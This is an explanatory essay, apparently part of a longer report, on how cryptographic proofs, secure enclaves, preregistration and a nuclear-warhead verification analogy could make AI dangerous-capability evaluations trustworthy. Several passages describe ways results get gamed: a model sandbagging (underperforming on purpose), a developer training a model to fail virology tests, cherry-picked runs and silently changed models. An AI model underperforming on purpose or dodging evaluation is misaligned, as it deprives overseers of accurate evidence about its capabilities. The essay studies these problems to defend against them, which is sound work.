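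The estimate covers only the first three steps of Larkfield's proof. FlashProve certifies replies that the reader can see, so anyone could grade them and work out the score. To hide the score and publish only "below 60%", Larkfield would need another proof showing that all 500 replies were genuine and that fewer than 300 were correct. That proof would have to cover the grading and almost three hours of single-thread checking. The published figures don't show what resources it would require.

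Language models often choose among several likely words at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If Larkfield could run each question five times and prove only the worst answer, a model with a 58% chance of answering correctly each time would score about 7% (0.58⁵). The statement therefore has to fix, before the test begins, how the model makes its random choices.

### Keeping the questions secret

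A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secrets from the verifier, but Larkfield, as the developer, still sees the evaluator's questions because it has to run its model on them to make the proof. A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets.

Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling when the developer sees the test. In their protocol, the auditor first chooses how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable. The developer then commits to its weights, and the auditor reveals the test material only after that, so the developer can't retrain the committed model to suit the questions. However, the auditor can't safely reuse those questions on the developer's next model, because the developer has already seen them.

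The protocol also takes less computation than proving full written answers, because it measures how well the model predicts text that the auditor supplies. For example, the auditor could supply a virology question with the correct answer, and the developer would prove how much probability the model gave to that answer. The model might give the supplied wording a low probability even if it could answer correctly in other words, so this is only an indirect measure of how much it could help an attacker.

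Liang and colleagues mainly consider a developer that wants its model to look capable, but a developer facing a dangerous-capability test has the opposite incentive. Before making the commitment, it could train the model to do badly on virology in general, without knowing any of the questions. The proof would then be valid, but the score would be weak evidence of the capabilities someone could recover with further training.

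The protocol also reveals the score, because the auditor checks whether it falls within the acceptable range. Larkfield could hide the score by moving that check inside the proof, as in the ten-question example.

*P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, instead makes the problems public and keeps the answers private. The problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One type is the discrete logarithm, such as finding a power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is the fourth power, since 3⁴ = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. With much larger numbers, finding the power is extremely difficult, but checking it takes a moment. In the other type, the solver must find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true.

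In P4Bench, a developer proves that it has a correct answer without publishing the answer, so later models can't learn it from the internet. But the proof doesn't show which model, if any, found the answer, and a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could submit nothing. P4Bench is therefore better suited to claims that a model can do something than to claims that it can't. Most questions about making a pathogen also lack a formula for checking whether an answer is correct.

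### Human graders and outside tools

Many dangerous-capability tests involve steps outside the model. An expert may have to judge a written laboratory plan, or an AI agent may search the web and run commands on another computer. Cryptographers call such an outside source of answers an oracle. Larkfield can prove that the model produced a plan, but it can't turn an expert's judgment of that plan into constraints, because the judgment isn't a calculation.

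Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every computation that uses an oracle, even if the verifier can run for much longer than the computation did.

Their argument uses a huge table. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as the structure of a new drug, and each column for a test of it. A zero means the drug passed that test. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. The entries are random, and with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, there is about a 37% chance that no such row exists.

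In that case, a cheat can pick any row, pretend that all its entries are zero, and follow the honest prover's instructions. The cheat then sends the same messages an honest prover would send if the row were all zeros. The verifier can catch the cheat only by looking up real entries in that row, so it has to know which row was picked, and that is the secret. A verifier that can reliably catch cheats will therefore also learn the secrets of honest provers.

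This theorem is about oracles in general and relies on their answers being random. A human grader's marks follow patterns, so private proofs may still be possible for some human-graded tests. But the theorem rules out a method that would work for all of them without further assumptions.

Chiesa and colleagues also avoided the problem by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. Every such computation can then have a zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. An expert could mark Larkfield's 500 answers and sign each mark. Without showing the public the answers or the marks, Larkfield could then prove that it had valid signatures for the answers its committed model produced, and that the total mark was below the threshold.

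The public would have to trust the expert to mark honestly and keep the signing key safe, and the expert would see all the answers. The expert would again be an outside reviewer, though with a much smaller job. The expert could mark the answers without seeing the weights or the rest of the company's evidence, and would not need to write a report that the company might redact.

The agent's tools need similar protection. If Larkfield ran the computer that its agent was supposed to attack, it could give the agent a broken command line and truthfully prove that the attack had failed. To prevent this, an independent operator would have to run the target and sign everything the target sent back to the agent.

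Proving long agent runs also takes a lot of computation. At FlashProve's rate, 100 million tokens would take ten and a half days on one graphics processor. That is practical with several processors, but the published rate applies to requests of about 1,000 tokens, and an agent may need far more text than that in its context. Attestable supports up to 16,000 tokens at a time, one-sixteenth of what Gemma can normally handle.

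### What a proof still leaks

A zero-knowledge proof limits what a verifier can learn from it, but the statement it proves can still reveal too much. If Larkfield could choose the threshold after seeing the score, a sceptical regulator would take "below 60%" to mean a score just under 60%.

Proofs that were easy to produce would strengthen this inference, because they would bring AI disclosure closer to the conditions of Grossman's unravelling argument. Vague claims would be harder to sustain, unless a law or an earlier promise fixed the threshold.

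Zero knowledge also does not stop readers from combining several proofs about the same score, so a developer still has to set its list of thresholds in advance.

The constraints can also reveal how the model is built. South and colleagues acknowledge that their system leaks the model's general architecture, because the verifier has to know what calculation it is checking. Liang and colleagues treat the architecture as public from the start. Exposing the architecture would be a serious obstacle for Anthropic, which withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team.

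Larkfield could disguise some details by adding dummy operations, so that models of different sizes had circuits of the same size. South and colleagues suggest that future systems could hide the number of layers in some models this way, though this would make the proofs larger. Otherwise, a rival might learn more about how Larkfield built its model from the circuit than the score would have revealed.

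### Who can judge the statement

Anyone can check a proof, but few people can tell whether the constraints match the claim in a press release. For instance, if Larkfield's grading program counted badly formatted answers as wrong, the company could still produce a valid proof that the model scored below 60%.

Google has already used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a dangerous capability. According to sysdesign-wiki, an online engineering reference, the company announced in early 2026 that it had greatly improved a quantum algorithm for breaking a widely used form of encryption. It published a proof that it had the algorithm, but not the algorithm itself. In April, the security firm Trail of Bits claimed to have beaten that proof in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google's proof came from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary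 computer program ran correctly. Anyone relying on such a proof also needs to examine the program, since a bug in it could let someone prove a false claim.

To make FlashProve easier to examine, Anthropic released a second, slower verifier written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The team also used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Someone still has to compare them by hand, and the program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified.

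ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could use such proofs to check that a company serves only approved models, without seeing their weights or hardware. The regulator could publish the approved commitments and a standard grading program, which independent experts could examine once for everyone. Larkfield would have less opportunity to write a misleading statement, and a journalist would only need to check that Larkfield's proof used the standard program.

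## What a correct attestation leaves unproved

A regulator who checks Larkfield's attestation or zero-knowledge proof can be almost certain that a particular model scored below 60% on a particular test. But the regulator really wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. To get from the score to that conclusion, the regulator has to accept five premises:

1. **Computation:** the computer ran the test and added up the marks correctly.
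2. **Identity:** the tested model is the one that people use.
3. **Validity:** the test measures the danger.
4. **Elicitation:** the testers brought out the most the model can do.
5. **Selection:** Larkfield has not left out a worse result.

If all five premises are true and the threshold is sensible, the risk is as Larkfield claims. Cryptography and secure hardware mainly support the first premise. If the regulator is 90% confident in each premise and its doubts are independent, it can be only 59% confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). A perfect proof of the computation would raise that to only 66% (0.9⁴).

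### Identity: which model answered

Developers often change a model after release without changing its name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. Researchers who had tested the model shortly before couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a safety claim is of little use later unless readers can identify the system it described.

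Ristea and Mavroudis examined a label that OpenAI attached to some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 labels from six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o that was supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one appeared on only 19% of replies. New hardware or serving software could change the label, so outsiders couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI had changed the weights.

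The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine give their models version names or dates, and seven publish numerical safety results. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety report.

An enclave can close this gap by serving the model as well as testing it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the serving enclave looks up the tested model's hash in the public log and stops if the weights don't match. It then signs each reply with a statement that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer. A customer who received a dangerous answer could show a regulator the signed reply as evidence that the test missed something.

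Zero-knowledge proofs can also tie each answer to weights the developer has committed to. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes this for reward models, which score other models' answers.

These checks can be both too strict and too lax. If Larkfield fine-tunes its model (trains it a little further) to improve its grammar, the hash of the weights changes completely and the old attestation no longer applies. But if Larkfield connects the model to a database of laboratory protocols without changing the weights, the hash stays the same even though the model may now be more useful to an attacker. Abraham and Bucknall list other changes that leave the weights untouched, including new instructions, different safety filters and more computation per answer.

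Larkfield should therefore commit to the whole configuration, including the tools, and say in advance which changes would require a new test. Abraham and Bucknall propose retesting after a change in capability, a drift in behaviour, or a change to particular components. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of services that sell AI coding agents, found that existing identity checks either wrongly flag honest providers after authorised changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It suggests that the provider's claim should cover a list of authorised configurations, and that an auditor should then check whether any of them could explain how the service behaves. For a risk finding, Larkfield would also have to test every configuration on the list, or at least show which was the most dangerous and test that.

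Outsiders can check a model for changes without the company's help by sending it the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis think this can detect accidental changes, but not deliberate ones by a provider that recognises the questions and tunes its new model to give the old answers. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or limit competitive use in ways that may deter outside testers.

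### Validity: whether the test measures the danger

Larkfield's 200 questions measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. A model might do this well but be poor at guiding a beginner through months of work, and no proof about the score can show how much that matters.

Test questions have to be secret as well as relevant. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographically certified test that its developer knew in advance and still do far worse on fresh questions. They therefore recommend test data that is independent of the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding verification devices to AI hardware, argues that secrecy is particularly important for preventing a developer from training a model to underperform on specific test tasks.

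Keeping the questions secret makes them harder to check, because every expert who reads them could leak them. A small panel could instead approve a pool of several thousand questions and sign the pool's hash. After Larkfield has committed to its weights, the enclave would draw 200 questions from the pool at random. The panel could then vouch for the pool without knowing which questions the model would face.

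The test also has to be large enough for the claim. Suppose an enclave makes 200 attempts to get a dangerous answer from Larkfield's model, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 15,000 dangerous answers in a million attempts. Larkfield could truthfully report no successes in 200 attempts, but it couldn't conclude that the model never gives dangerous answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers publish only the claim their data supports, and that outside evaluators judge whether a test has enough attempts and covers enough kinds of harm.

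### Elicitation: how hard the testers tried

A proven score can be well below the model's best. In the Cambridge enclave prototype, the compressed Llama-3.1 scored 51.4% on general knowledge. Schnabl and colleagues cite a published score of 66.7% for Llama when testers showed it five worked examples first, and they attribute about half of the gap to the prompting. An attestation of 51.4% would therefore be true, even though a tester could get a score about 15 points higher with ordinary methods.

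An evaluator can reduce this problem by assigning elicitation to people who want a high score. For example, it could give an outside team a fixed budget and pay a bonus for each point the team adds to the developer's own result. The attestation could include the budget and a hash of the team's set-up. Readers would then know how much effort went into the score, though a better method might still appear later.

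Extra effort may not help if the model is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), but evidence from its training could. The proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees would let a developer prove that it had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. If Larkfield's model suddenly got worse at virology while still improving at the rest of biology, the company would have to explain why.

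In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang go further and propose a way to prove that a training run followed a plan the developer committed to in advance. The proofs could also enforce rules about the training data, which might rule out some ways of deliberately weakening a model. They estimate that building a working version would take about three years and that using it would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training. However, their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after the initial training, when a developer could teach a model to underperform on purpose. Until it does, regulators will have to rely largely on what the people who trained the model tell them.

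### Selection: the results nobody sees

Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best score. A company testing for dangerous capabilities would instead have reason to publish the lowest score.

Neither a valid proof nor a sealed commitment prevents a company from running a test several times and reporting only a favorable score. If the true ability of Larkfield's next model were 62%, just above the 60% threshold, ten runs of the 200-question test would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one score below 60%, which the company could then prove and publish.

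A public register of planned tests would make this harder. Sealed commitments reveal how many results a developer has chosen to seal, whereas a register lists each test before anyone knows the result. Larkfield's entry could contain:

- the hashes of the model's configuration and the question pool
- the threshold and what Larkfield will do if the model reaches it
- the number of runs and the elicitation budget
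- the date by which Larkfield will publish the verdict.

The enclave could require an entry number before running a test and include the number in its attestation. An entry still empty after its due date would show that a result was missing.

Scientists call this preregistration. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends preregistering the types of harm, the sampling method and the decision rule, so that a developer can't redefine success afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

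But preregistration is not yet normal in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require it, and warned that it can lengthen projects and cause researchers more stress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites PREP-eval, a preregistration protocol written for AI evaluations, as forthcoming.

No register can prove that Larkfield ran no unlisted tests, since the company has the weights and can test them on its own computers. Keeping the official questions secret helps, because Larkfield then has to go through the evaluator to use them, and the evaluator can count the runs. The company could still try the model on its own questions first and register a test only when it expected a good result. A regulator could prevent this by requiring an entry for every model above a certain size, or every three months, so that a missing test would also be visible.

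Rivals would also learn from a new entry in the register that Larkfield had a model ready to test. Larkfield could leave out the model's name, but the dates would still show how often it produced new models. If that revealed too much, the evaluator could keep the register private and publish only the number of overdue results.

### The warhead that gives a flat reading

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Under a disarmament treaty, they may have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. They could use a sealed computer that measures the object and shows only a green or red light, much as an enclave could release only a verdict. The drawback, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), is that the country that owns the warhead has to be sure the computer won't leak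 secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that country hasn't tampered with it.

In 2014, they proposed a method in which nobody records the secret during the inspection. It works as follows:

1. The host and the inspector agree on a total count for every detector, such as 1,200.
2. The host works out how many neutrons each detector would record if a beam passed through a genuine warhead. Dense parts block more neutrons, so these counts would reveal the design. Suppose they are 500 at one detector and 900 at another.
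3. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of its expected count, in this case 700 and 300.
4. The beam passes through the object. If the object is genuine, both detectors end up at about 1,200, and so do all the others.

The inspector sees a flat reading with random noise. Anyone could have predicted this without seeing a warhead, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from it.

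A host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspection includes a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine. The host prepares a set of detectors for each object, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of using it on the reference warhead instead and getting an uneven reading. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

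Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on steel and aluminium cubes. A matching arrangement gave a flat reading, and three of the four fakes stood out. In the fourth, they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one. The difference was small enough for chance to produce it about 1.3% of the time, so they recommended repeated testing or a stricter criterion for such cases.

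The method's weak point is the reference warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the objects could match each other and still be equivalent to "an empty container". Their conference version, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, added that the reference has to be present at every inspection and that the inspector has to trust its history each time.

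Inspectors can get a trustworthy reference warhead by taking one from active service. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors and hosts pick a weapon at random and guard it together under seals. A country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on to deter an attack. In Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), the inspector instead measures many warheads, including some chosen from deployed missiles. If they all match and at least some are real, they must all be real.

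Larkfield's tested model corresponds to the reference warhead. Hashes can show that every model in service matches it, but they can't show that it was representative of what Larkfield can build. An evaluator could copy the missile-base visit by choosing, at random and without warning, a model that customers or Larkfield's own researchers were using. Larkfield couldn't give those users a model that was bad at everything without harming its business or research, but few of them would notice if the model underperformed only on virology.

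### Where the comparison fails

Showing that two pieces of software match is much easier than showing that two warheads match. Comparing hashes is exact and takes moments, whereas Marleau and colleagues estimated that one warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. An honest mistake in measuring a warhead can also reveal secrets. For example, if the warhead is slightly misaligned with the detectors, the reading is no longer flat and shows part of the design.

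Software is much harder to guard, however, because it can be copied. A warhead can be in only one place, so seals can show that nobody has swapped or altered it. Larkfield could leave its tested model under seal, copy the weights, fine-tune the copy and run it in another building. A company that deletes a model may also have other copies, whereas a country that dismantles a warhead has one fewer.

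Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that an auditor install a device on the network between the computers used for a training run to record hashes of the data that passes through. This would make it much harder for the company to invent records of training that never took place. But the device can observe only the computers it connects, so an auditor would also need a way to find any others.

Another difference is that a warhead inspector only has to establish that an object is a warhead, which everyone agrees is dangerous, while the danger of an AI model is itself in dispute. A dangerous-capability evaluation is more like an older kind of warhead check, which tests for agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues warned that a host that knows the thresholds for such a check also knows exactly which ways of cheating will work.

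### What reviewers can check better

Human reviewers are worse than cryptography at checking computations. If Larkfield altered five of 500 marks, a reviewer who re-marked 20 random answers would have less than a 20% chance of finding any of them, while a proof would cover all 500. Reviewers also can't recognise a model by looking at its weights, and without an attestation they usually have to trust the company about which model is answering.

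Human reviewers are much better than cryptographic checks at judging validity and elicitation. A virologist can see that a set of questions tests textbook facts instead of practical skill. An experienced tester who gets a suspiciously low score can change the set-up and try again. Reviewers can also ask staff about tests that were never registered, if they can do so in private. But they are no more likely than a cryptographic check to find a secret copy of a model unless someone tells them about it or they can inspect records of how the company uses its computers.

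Reviewers could approve Larkfield's questions and elicitation methods and sign the hashes of both, and the enclave could include their signatures in its attestation. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' judgement of the test, but not Larkfield's word that it had used the test they approved. If the reviewers later decided the questions were too easy, they could publicly withdraw their approval, and anyone relying on the attestation would know Larkfield needed to test the model again.
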